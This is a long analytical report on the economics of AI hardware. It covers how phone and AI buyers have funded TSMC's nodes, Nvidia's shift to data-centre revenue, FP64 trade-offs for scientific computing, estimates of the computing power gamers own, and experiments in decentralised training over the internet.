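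Game cards and Rubin GPUs differ most in the parts that matter for large models. Game cards use GDDR memory, while Rubin GPUs use HBM. Nvidia's specifications for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs work out to about 300 gigabytes of HBM per GPU, with a bandwidth of 20 terabytes a second. Fast links join 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack so they can work on one model together, whereas a game card normally works alone.

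Rubin also devotes far more of its capacity to low-precision arithmetic. It can do 130 trillion operations a second on the 32-bit numbers that games mainly use, and up to 50,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers during inference. Game cards can use low-precision units to sharpen images, but don't need them on that scale.

Nvidia has begun to design different chips for different parts of AI work. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025). Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed than decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which combines the Rubin GPU with the Vera CPU, now also includes the Groq 3 LPU, according to *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26* (2026). The formula helps to explain this, because large enough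 sales can cover the cost of designing a chip for even one stage of AI work.

### Do specialised chips slow the progress of general ones?

Thompson and Spanuth warned that this success would harm everyone else. Buyers who switch to specialised chips stop contributing to the fixed costs of general ones. Makers of general chips then have to raise prices or release new generations less often, so general chips improve more slowly. That lowers g in the formula, which makes specialised chips worth buying for still more users, and the cycle repeats. Applications with specialised chips end up in a "fast lane" and the rest in a "slow lane".

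Their main evidence was that Intel's spending on factories and research had risen over a decade from 60 per cent of its production costs to more than 100 per cent, and that in 2016 it began introducing a new process node every three years instead of every two. They calculated that if such trends continued, the market could support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032. They took this to mean that manufacturers would have to slow down sharply within about ten years. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going beyond 7 nanometres would be worth the money.

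The industry has moved beyond 7 nanometres to nodes such as TSMC's N3, two generations later, and TSMC has continued to develop new ones. AI buyers came to want the most advanced nodes, including N3. Thompson and Spanuth had expected specialised chips to do little to support leading-edge manufacturing, because older processes were often cheaper for such chips, and the 28-nanometre TPU had seemed to confirm this.

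The warning was based on treating general chip designs and advanced factories as one market. That was nearly true of Intel, which designed and made its own processors, but the two are separate at a foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. A buyer who replaces CPUs with TPUs stops paying for CPU designs but may still help pay for the manufacturing process TSMC uses to make both. Makers of phone and PC processors can then use technology that AI orders help to finance, although they also have to compete with AI buyers for wafers.

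The prediction about general processors is harder to test. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* reported that the speed of a single CPU core was improving by just 3 per cent a year by 2018. But most of the slowdown came before AI buyers began to leave. It started in about 2004, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors, and faster chips began to overheat. Thompson and Spanuth themselves call such physical limits perhaps the most important outside cause. Specialised chips may have slowed CPU improvement further, but the decline began too early for them to have started it.

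The paper was more accurate about who would lose out. It predicted trouble for users, such as climate modellers, who run demanding calculations but would order too few chips to cover the cost of designing one. These users did move from CPUs to GPUs, but they now depend on chips whose designers put AI first.

### Scientific computing on chips shaped by AI

Simulations of weather, molecules or airflow usually need double precision (FP64), which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can grow over billions of steps and spoil the result. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers. Halving the bits per number lets a chip move twice as many numbers through the same memory connection and makes the arithmetic units smaller, so AI buyers gain when designers replace FP64 units with low-precision ones.

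Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) gives the FP64 speed of recent chips in teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second.

| Chip | FP64, general units | FP64, matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 37 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 200 (emulated) |
| AMD MI430X, due in 2027 | 288 | no separate figure |

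Between the H100 and the B200, peak speed for 8-bit numbers more than doubled, while matrix multiplication with 64-bit numbers (FP64) lost almost half its speed. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* observes that many customers who replace an H100-generation chip with its successor pay more for less FP64 performance, and suggests buying used H100s. The B300 cut FP64 performance by 97 per cent from the B200's level.

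Nvidia also reduces its chips' speed in other number formats when AI demand moves away from them. The B300 does 307 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, the format Google's first TPU used, while the B200 does 9,000 trillion, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA: FP64-Berechnungen bleiben ein wichtiger Faktor*.

Rubin restores FP64 to 33 teraflops, one less than the four-year-old H100. Nvidia's figure of 200 teraflops relies on emulation, in which software splits each high-precision number into several low-precision ones, multiplies these on the Tensor Cores and adds up the results. Similarly, one can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on paper using only two-digit multiplications. The numbers are split into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, each part of the first is multiplied by each part of the second, and the four products are added with the right number of zeros. Emulation takes many more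 steps than direct calculation, but the Tensor Cores are so fast that it still finishes sooner.

FP64 emulation works well for multiplying large, full matrices. But many simulations also process long lists of numbers one by one, or matrices made up mostly of zeros, and there emulation can't always replace real FP64 units. AMD has reservations about how well emulation works in real applications (TechBriefly, 2026). It has a commercial reason to say so, since it is selling a chip with 288 teraflops of native FP64, but Nvidia's own plans also suggest that emulation doesn't meet every need.

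On 16 November 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for high-performance computing (large scientific calculations). It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, up from 28,672 in the standard Rubin, and circuits that fetch scattered data more efficiently. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers from the core count that it may combine four pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia expects to release it in 2028. The company has not given its speed in 64-bit (FP64) arithmetic, but Dan Ernst, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing products, has mentioned native FP64 matrix units for this line.

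Supercomputing centres ordering machines before then have made different choices. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States picked AMD's MI430X for Discovery, the successor to Frontier, and France will use the same chip in Alice Recoque. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two American laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley and Los Alamos, chose the Vera Rubin platform, according to Nvidia (2026). A rack of 144 Rubin GPUs provides about 5,000 teraflops of native FP64 and more than 7 million teraflops of low-precision AI arithmetic.

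These laboratories still gain something from AI spending. Many simulations are limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, and HBM has become much faster. Nvidia's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, could read 732 gigabytes a second from memory, and Rubin can read about 27 times as much. A simulation limited by memory speed could run far faster on Rubin than on an older GPU even if FP64 arithmetic had not improved, but one limited by native FP64 arithmetic would run no faster on Rubin than on an H100.

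AI developers have also become a reason to build chips for science. Dion Harris of Nvidia, quoted in Hardwareluxx, argues that FP64 simulations give researchers reliable results for training and checking AI models that imitate those simulations. Nvidia is marketing Rubin HPC partly for AI agents that propose a molecule or a design and then test it by simulation. If agents run enough of these tests, AI companies will want FP64 too, and chipmakers will no longer need to justify such chips by scientists' orders alone.

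## Who pays for the factories and buys their output now?

Designing a chip costs far less than building the factories that make it. Market Business News reports that TSMC's capital spending, most of it on factories and equipment, was $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026. For most of the past decade, phone sales funded much of TSMC's capital spending, and AI companies used the resulting technology a year or more later. AI now accounts for most of TSMC's growth and nearly all of Nvidia's revenue, but phone makers still tend to be the first large buyers of chips made on a new node.

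### How the iPhone paid for TSMC's new nodes

Apple decided in 2008 to design its own phone processors, and the first appeared in the iPhone 4 in 2010. Samsung made them, but it was becoming Apple's main rival in phones, so Apple looked for another manufacturer. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, turned the work down because he thought the volume would not justify the low margin. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, accepted it. Apple wanted so much 20-nanometre capacity that it suggested TSMC cut its dividend to pay for the factories. TSMC borrowed the money and committed $10 billion in 2013, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Chang later said that he had bet the company but had not thought he would lose.

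TSMC invested an average of only $2.4 billion a year from 2005 to 2009, and Apple had not promised to remain a customer. In 2015 Apple gave Samsung more than 60 per cent of the orders for its next phone processor. TSMC responded by speeding up its 10-nanometre node, and from 2016 it made all of Apple's main processors.

Apple's payments to TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. Its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9 per cent to a peak of 25 per cent, then settled at 20 per cent. Apple sold about 200 million iPhones a year and released new models every autumn, so TSMC could plan each node around a very large order with a fixed date. Between 2019 and 2022, TSMC invested $98 billion, more than in the previous 14 years together.

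Apple also contributed hundreds of engineers, who worked at TSMC's headquarters and helped write the design kits that set out what a new node can make. Other customers later joined Apple at Fab 18, the site in southern Taiwan that makes Apple's most advanced chips. Fab 18 had 4 customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025.

Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that TSMC could not have afforded to develop new nodes so quickly without the iPhone. That is plausible for TSMC, but it is less certain that AI needed Apple in particular. They also think that Intel's foundry business would be ten years more mature if Otellini had agreed to make the iPhone's processor, in which case AI companies might now be buying their wafers from Intel. AI chips depended on some manufacturer having orders for hundreds of millions of phone processors a year, but which manufacturer mattered less.

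### What AI chips gained by arriving later

A new node produces many faulty chips at first. Engineers then find the causes one by one, and the yield, the share of chips that work, goes up. Large chips suffer much more from defects than small ones, because a single defect can ruin a whole chip. In the simplest model, which scatters defects at random,

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area.

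Suppose a phone processor covers 1 square centimetre and the main piece of silicon in an AI chip covers 8. A wafer then has room for about 600 phone processors or 60 of the AI pieces. The table assumes a wafer price of $20,000, Epoch AI's central estimate for N3.

| Defects per cm² | Phone yield | Cost per working phone chip | AI yield | Cost per working AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (early) | 61% | $55 | 2% | $18,200 |
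| 0.2 | 82% | $41 | 20% | $1,650 |
| 0.1 (mature) | 90% | $37 | 45% | $740 |

A phone maker that buys early pays about 1.5 times as much per chip as it would later, whereas an AI chip designer would pay about 25 times as much. The actual increase for AI chips is smaller, though the gap between the two buyers remains large, because designers add spare units and switch off faulty ones. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced nodes at 50 to 85 per cent. Phone makers could afford the early wafers, and their orders gave TSMC the production experience that made the node usable for large chips.

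Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have followed the iPhone onto each of these nodes.

| Node family | First iPhone to use it | First Nvidia data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|
| N16 | 2015 | P100, 2016 |
| N7 | 2018 | A100, 2020 |
| N5 | 2020 | H100, 2022 |
| N3 | 2023 | Rubin, 2026 |

Waiting also gave AI companies better versions of each node. Apple used N3 from the start, including the troubled first version. Google designed its seventh-generation TPU for N3E, a cheaper revision, and Nvidia designed Rubin for the later N3P, as Chiam and colleagues report. But while these companies waited, their AI chips used more power or did less work than the newest node would have allowed.

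### The first buyers of HBM, CoWoS and extreme ultraviolet light

Gaming provided the first customers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but contributed little to the cost of expanding its production. AMD and SK Hynix developed HBM together, and its first major product was AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a 2015 gaming card. HBM was expensive, and AMD later went back to ordinary graphics memory for its gaming cards. Nvidia put HBM into the P100 in 2016, and data-centre buyers, who could pay more for fast memory, became its main market.

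The first customer for TSMC's CoWoS packaging was Xilinx, which made programmable chips for communications equipment and for testing new chip designs. In 2011 Xilinx used CoWoS to join four pieces of silicon into a processor too large to make economically in one piece. The market for these chips was small, and CoWoS remained a small business until AI chips required it.

Apple helped make packaging a large business for TSMC. In 2016 it funded the development of InFO, the thin package that phones use. TSMC earned $1.8 billion from InFO in 2018, three times as much as from CoWoS. By 2025 InFO revenue had roughly doubled to more than $3.5 billion, while CoWoS brought in between $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion. Kundojjala and colleagues credit InFO with creating the packaging industry on which AI chips now rely. But CoWoS is older than InFO and runs on separate lines, so Apple's contribution was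 probably indirect. Its orders gave TSMC a reason to keep investing in packaging and to train people in it.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) was the most expensive of the three to develop. It prints circuit patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines use, which allows finer detail. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, agreed to buy 23 per cent of its shares for about €3.9 billion and to put a further €1.4 billion into its research, mainly on EUV. Intel paid more than half. At the time, the three companies earned most of their money from memory and from chips for PCs, servers and phones.

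Phones were also the first high-volume use of EUV. Samsung and TSMC both made phone processors with it in 2019, and Apple followed with its 2020 iPhone. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU made with EUV was the H100, in 2022. AI therefore depended on other markets more for EUV than for the other two technologies, because those markets paid for both the research and the first years of production.

### Nvidia's customers have changed places

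Data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 7 per cent in the quarter that ended in January 2016 to 93 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The table's first two rows come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results* and its last from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The other rows come from Nvidia's own results, and the January 2025 split is calculated from growth rates that NVIDIA (2026) gave a year later.

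| Quarter ended | Total revenue | Data centre | Data-centre share | All other markets | Of which gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | $1.4bn | $0.1bn | 7% | $1.3bn | $0.8bn |
| January 2017 | $2.2bn | $0.3bn | 14% | $1.9bn | $1.3bn |
| January 2025 | $39.3bn | $35.6bn | 91% | $3.7bn | $2.5bn |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $62.3bn | 91% | $5.8bn | $3.7bn |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | $75.2bn | 92% | $6.4bn | not reported |
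| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $89.0bn | 93% | $7.2bn | not reported |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | $107.6bn | 93% | $8.2bn | not reported |

Data-centre revenue overtook gaming revenue for good in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Nvidia changed its reporting categories twice in this period. At the start of 2016 it divided its revenue mainly by type of chip, into GPUs, Tegra processors and other income (AnandTech, *NVIDIA Announces Q4 FY 2016 Results*). It then switched to five markets, and in its results for April 2026 it kept the data-centre category but merged the other four (gaming, professional graphics, cars, and a remainder that includes sales to PC makers) into one called edge computing. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters that Nvidia had reported both ways and found that the new category equals the sum of the four old ones. The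 data-centre share is therefore comparable throughout, but Nvidia has not reported gaming separately since January 2026.

Both of the new categories mix AI with other uses. Data-centre revenue includes supercomputers for science. Edge computing covers PCs and game consoles, but also workstations and robots, according to NVIDIA (2026), and some customers buy these to run AI models. The split also gives little indication of which type of chip Nvidia sold. Its accounts for October 2026 separately report $9.8 billion in revenue from graphics products, $1.6 billion more than all edge computing revenue, so at least $1.6 billion of the graphics revenue must have come from data centres.

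Nvidia's gaming revenue has grown, even as its share of the company's total revenue has shrunk. It rose from $4.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2017, according to NVIDIA (2017), to a record $16.0 billion in the year that ended in January 2026. But Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the latter year, more than its entire gaming revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $7.05 billion on research and development and earned $7.2 billion from all of edge computing, as NVIDIA (2026) reported.

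Sales to gamers once funded an architecture that AI researchers could use cheaply. Data-centre customers now fund most of the architecture, and game cards use a version of it. If Nvidia stopped selling game cards, it would lose a profitable business and some of the programmers who learn CUDA at home, but it could still afford to design AI chips.

### Who supplies TSMC's revenue

TSMC has a wider range of customers. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 68 per cent of its revenue and phones 21 per cent, Market Business News reports. Cars made up another 4 per cent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). In early 2020, phones made up nearly half and high-performance computing about a third.

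High-performance computing is a much broader category than AI. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* points out that it runs from cheap PC processors and game-console chips to server processors and the largest AI chips. It also includes Apple's chips for Macs and tablets. The 68 per cent is therefore well above AI's share.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent about $7.0 billion on wafers for their AI chips in 2025 and $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging. Together this equals about 13 per cent of TSMC's revenue of $122 billion, whereas high-performance computing made up more than half. Apple alone paid TSMC $24 billion. The 13 per cent is a low estimate of AI's share because it leaves out other AI chip designers and all the networking chips and general-purpose processors in AI data centres.

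AI's share has risen a lot since then. TSMC's quarterly revenue grew from $33.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $46.7 billion a year later. High-performance computing accounted for about 95 per cent of the increase, growing from about $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while phone revenue barely changed, going from about $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion. If high-performance computing revenue from everything except AI chips had stayed at its 2025 level, AI would have made up roughly 37 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate is rough because sales of PC and server processors also changed during the year.

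TSMC pays for new factories mainly out of what customers pay for wafers. It could also draw on savings. At the end of September, it held $93.6 billion more in cash than it owed, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)*. Its capital spending that quarter was $13.84 billion, or 30 per cent of revenue. If each market contributed in proportion to its revenue, sales of chips for high-performance computing funded $9.4 billion of this and sales of phone chips funded $2.9 billion.

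Phone revenue could no longer fund investment on this scale. TSMC's capital spending in the quarter exceeded its entire phone revenue by about $4 billion, even before the cost of materials, energy and staff. Without AI orders, however, TSMC would need far fewer new factories, and phone revenue could still fund a slower expansion, as it did before 2020.

### How large is AI's share of the wafers?

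Estimates of AI's share of advanced wafers for 2025 and 2026 differ by a factor of five or six, but the two groups that made them counted different things. Epoch AI puts the share at about 12 per cent in 2025. Chiam and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put AI at just under 60 per cent of N3 wafers in 2026 and forecast 86 per cent for 2027.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
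| Year | 2025 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Wafers | N3 and N5 families, from all foundries | N3 family at TSMC |
| Products | AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | All AI chips, plus the general-purpose processors and networking chips used with them |
| AI's share | 10–12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

AI's share of chip output depends most on the node. In 2025 most AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, used the N5 family, which had a large supply shared with many other products. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more N3 wafers that year than Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD combined. In 2026 Nvidia and Amazon began moving their main AI chips to N3, which Google and AMD had already adopted, so AI's share of N3 output rose very quickly.

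A rough conversion puts the two estimates on the same basis. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.54 million a year at that rate. AI's 60 per cent share would be about 920,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world supply of N3 and N5 wafers in the same quarter was equivalent to 4.34 million a year. AI's N3 wafers would therefore make up about 21 per cent of Epoch AI's estimated supply.

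AI chips made on N5 add to this. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026. If AI designers also bought 400,000 N5 wafers, roughly the number of advanced wafers they used in 2025, their share of the combined supply would be about 30 per cent. AI designers can thus buy well over half of N3 wafers but still only a minority of all advanced wafers.

AI's share of N3 is forecast to reach 86 per cent in 2027, partly because phone makers plan to move to N2. When they leave, AI's share goes up even if AI companies buy no more wafers than before. Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is speeding up this move.

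Epoch AI has published two estimates of the four designers' share of wafer supply. Its first analysis put the share at about 12 per cent of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and its fuller dataset puts it at about 10 per cent of roughly 3.8 million. Both work out at about 400,000 wafers, so the shares differ because the estimates of total supply differ. The designers' estimated share of CoWoS capacity also fell slightly, from over 90 per cent to about 87 per cent.

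AI's dominance of HBM and CoWoS is much less sensitive to such choices, because few other products use either. The four designers bought about 66 per cent of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and 90 per cent in 2025, reaching 97 per cent in the last quarter. Their share of CoWoS capacity peaked at 99 per cent in early 2025 and fell to 84 per cent by the end of the year as TSMC expanded its packaging lines.

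Some of the remaining HBM went to Chinese AI chip companies, which built up large stocks in late 2024 before American export controls took effect. None of the remaining HBM went to phones or PCs. The four designers spent $31.5 billion on HBM in 2025, out of $52.1 billion on all components.

### Will phones or AI lead the next nodes?

Phone makers are good first buyers for a node because they order small chips in huge numbers and release new models every year. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast in January 2026 that Apple would take 48 per cent of the wafers from N2, the node after N3, and 67 per cent from A14, a later node. (TSMC's A14 and A16 nodes are unrelated to the Apple phone processors of the same names.) TSMC is designing A14 for both phones and data centres from the start.

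At 48 per cent, Apple would take less than half of a new node for the first time in a decade, but phones, rather than AI chips, could still take most of the early N2 wafers. The figure appears to include A16, a version of N2 for data-centre chips. Phones will skip A16, so Apple's share of N2 itself should be higher than 48 per cent. Qualcomm and MediaTek, which supply processors to other phone makers, are also likely to move to N2. N2 accounted for 8 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 per cent in the second.

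TSMC's advanced A16 process is the best evidence for the opposite view. In most chips, power wires compete with signal wires for space because both run above the transistors. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which is most useful for large chips that draw a lot of power. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Nvidia to benefit much more than Apple. Data centres will therefore have to provide the first large orders for A16. But A16 uses the same kind of transistor as N2, so its buyers will still benefit from what TSMC learns by making phone chips on N2.

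AI designers also have less reason now to wait for a new node to mature. AMD makes the computing parts of its MI400, an AI chip due in 2026, on N2 and the supporting parts on N3. Splitting a chip means that a defect ruins one small piece instead of the whole chip. In the earlier example, a working piece of 8 square centimetres cost $18,200 on an immature node. If the designer divides it into four pieces of 2 square centimetres, 37 per cent of the pieces work, and a set of four good ones costs about $900. Joining the pieces makes packaging more expensive, and some packages fail. But a designer who can test the pieces first and discard the bad ones can use a new node years before it would suit a single large chip.

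AI also leads in commitments to suppliers. Apple's purchase commitments to its manufacturers peaked at $71 billion in 2022 and were $56 billion in 2025. Nvidia's supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, although much of the latest increase was for memory. For years only Apple could promise TSMC enough orders to justify a new generation of factories. Kundojjala and colleagues now count two such customers.

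The forecasts for Apple may already be out of date. In January, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to overtake Apple as a buyer of N3 wafers only by the last quarter of 2027. In March, Chiam and colleagues, at the same firm, forecast that AI would take 86 per cent of N3 output in 2027. That would leave Apple with at most 14 per cent. Nvidia would need only about a sixth of AI's wafers to pass it, and would almost certainly get them well before the end of the year. If the outlook for N3 could change this much in two months, the forecast of 67 per cent for A14, which is further away, deserves little confidence.

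Apple could also move some orders elsewhere, though probably not enough to matter much to TSMC. Kundojjala and colleagues consider a case in which Apple moves a fifth of the wafers for its basic Mac chips to Intel. Intel would earn about $630 million, less than 3 per cent of what Apple paid TSMC in 2025. Moving its main phone processors would be much harder, because Apple plans each year's phone around TSMC's nodes and would risk two to three years of inferior products.

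Over the next few years, phone makers will most likely remain the largest early buyers of N2, while AI companies take that role on A16. A14 could go either way. Phone makers would still take many of the faulty early wafers on N2, but high-performance computing would provide most of the money for building the factories. AI companies would then depend on phone makers more for their large orders of small chips, on which TSMC can practise, than for funding.

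## Which AI work still runs on consumer chips?

AI companies train their largest models on data-centre chips, and gamers no longer pay for most of Nvidia's research. But many people still use gaming graphics cards and personal computers for smaller AI work, because they can't get data-centre chips or don't need them. Together these consumer chips have a lot of computing power, but it is hard to combine for one big project. It is also hard to restrict, because most of the owners only want to play games.

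### Researchers, home users and Chinese firms

University researchers use game cards because the cards are cheap. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) presents a program that trains or adapts a model with 7 billion weights on a mid-range game card with 16 gigabytes of memory, or one with 32 billion weights on four RTX 4090s. Training stores several numbers for each weight, which normally take up far more memory than such a card has. The program therefore moves some of these numbers to the PC's main memory and recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them.

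There is no reliable count of game cards in university labs, but a rough calculation shows what one card can do. Training takes about

operations = 6 × weights × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. D-Central's *AI GPU Database*, a hardware seller's list, estimates that the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top game card, does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so it should do about 420 trillion on 8-bit numbers. At 30 per cent of that speed, a realistic rate for training, it could adapt the 7-billion-weight model to 10 million tokens of new text in about an hour. Training the same model from scratch on 140 billion tokens would take a year and a half. One card is therefore enough to modify an existing model but rarely enough to make a new one.

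People who run open models at home need enough memory to hold the weights. At 4 bits each, 60 billion weights take up 30 gigabytes, which just fits in the RTX 5090's 32. The card reads 1,792 gigabytes a second and has to read every weight for each token it writes, so it can write at most about 60 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one reader. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* points out that Apple's Macs can hold larger models than any gaming card because their processor and graphics units share one pool of memory.

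Most home users leave no public record, but some volunteer their machines for shared projects. Pluralis, a company that organises training over the internet, used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to train a model with 7.5 billion weights, according to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Its next large run, in May and June 2026, drew requests to join from 612 different internet addresses. These numbers cover only the keenest enthusiasts, and far more people probably run models privately.

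Firms in China have turned to game cards because US export rules have limited their access to data-centre chips since October 2022. The number of cards they use for AI is unknown, but China's total supply of AI compute gives some idea of how much the cards could contribute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures supply in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, about 1,980 trillion operations a second. An RTX 5090 peaks at 420 trillion, so it counts as 0.21. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The total was therefore around 2 million, and providing a tenth of it would take more than 900,000 RTX 5090s. Game cards may be important to individual firms, but they probably make up a small part of China's AI compute.

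### How much computing power do gamers own?

Epoch AI leaves game cards out of its sales data, and Nvidia does not publish how many it sells. Its gaming revenue allows a rough estimate:

consumer compute = (gaming revenue ÷ Nvidia's revenue per card) × H100-equivalents per card.

Nvidia's annual results show gaming revenue of about $47 billion for the four financial years that ended in January 2026. The RTX 5090 went on sale at $2,000. If Nvidia receives two-thirds of that and the rest goes to board makers and shops, $47 billion corresponds to about 35 million RTX 5090s. Each is equivalent to 0.21 H100s, so together they equal 7.5 million H100s. Gamers mostly buy cheaper cards, but those cards and the previous generation offer similar amounts of arithmetic per dollar, so treating all the revenue as RTX 5090 sales has little effect on the total.

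Card speed is a bigger source of error. Nvidia's game cards run about twice as fast if they keep their running totals in a less precise format, which is often good enough for running a model but risky for training one. Using that higher speed doubles the estimate to 15 million. Nvidia's share of the retail price is also an assumption, and if Nvidia received only half the retail price, both estimates would rise by a third. The estimate leaves out graphics chips from AMD, Intel and Apple, but counts some revenue from laptops and consoles as if it came from separate cards.

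Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts sales in the last quarter of that year at about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, cumulative sales would have reached about 42 million by the end of September 2026.

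Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in 2026, so the second column of the table includes all $21.8 billion of its edge computing revenue from February to October. The figures for game cards are therefore upper limits.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 20 | 42 |
| Game cards, lower speed | 7.5 | up to 11 |
| Game cards, higher speed | 15 | up to 22 |
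| Game cards as a share of AI chips | 37–75% | up to 26–52% |

Gamers thus own a surprisingly large amount of arithmetic, though AI chips are pulling away from them quickly.

### Why the ratio overstates what game cards can do

Large models need memory as well as arithmetic. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It fits on two of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, joined by fast links, but would need 16 RTX 5090 gaming cards. If those cards were in different homes, every token would pass through all of them over the internet. At 28 milliseconds per step, the median delay in Pluralis's 2026 run, that would add almost half a second per token.

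Training makes heavier demands on the links. In the simplest method, every machine holds a full copy of the model, works through its own examples and then shares its corrections with the others. Each exchange takes roughly

time = 2 × weights × bits per weight ÷ link speed,

because every machine has to send its corrections and receive the combined result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model of 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V3, with corrections of 32 bits each and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. One exchange takes about 8 days. The model needs about 235,000 of them, so training would take 5,000 years, however fast the cards were.

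The gap in usefulness is also growing faster than the gap in arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 analysis that accounts for memory and links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### What training on scattered machines has achieved

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that the researcher Ege Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Since then, several groups have trained smaller models over the internet, mainly by sending much less data.

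A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute as one to get the same result. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much as a single data centre.

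The largest model to complete a full run this way is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. The sites sent each other only the largest changes, at 2 bits per number, which cut the data sent more than 146-fold (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The model answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 2, a model of similar size from 2023, scored 65.6 per cent after training on nearly twice as much text.

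Covenant-72B shows that training can work over ordinary internet connections, but it provides little evidence about training on gaming GPUs. Each site needed at least eight B200s, which are data-centre GPUs, because each site had to hold the whole model. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, puts the total at about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

Pluralis divides the model instead, so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to a machine with the next few. A single game card can then help train a model too large for its memory. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with 330 outside machines joining and leaving. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55 per cent of these machines, and the others had workstation cards or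 a small data-centre GPU. When many contributors left at once, training got worse for a few thousand steps and then recovered.

The run still relied on its organiser, Pluralis. The first and last parts of the model, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the pooled computing power, ran only on Pluralis's machines, and Pluralis also supplied some of the machines for the parts in between. Contributors needed a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, which rules out most gaming cards, and no more than about 60 could take part at a time. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. At that rate, about 26 H100s in one building could have done the same work in the same time.

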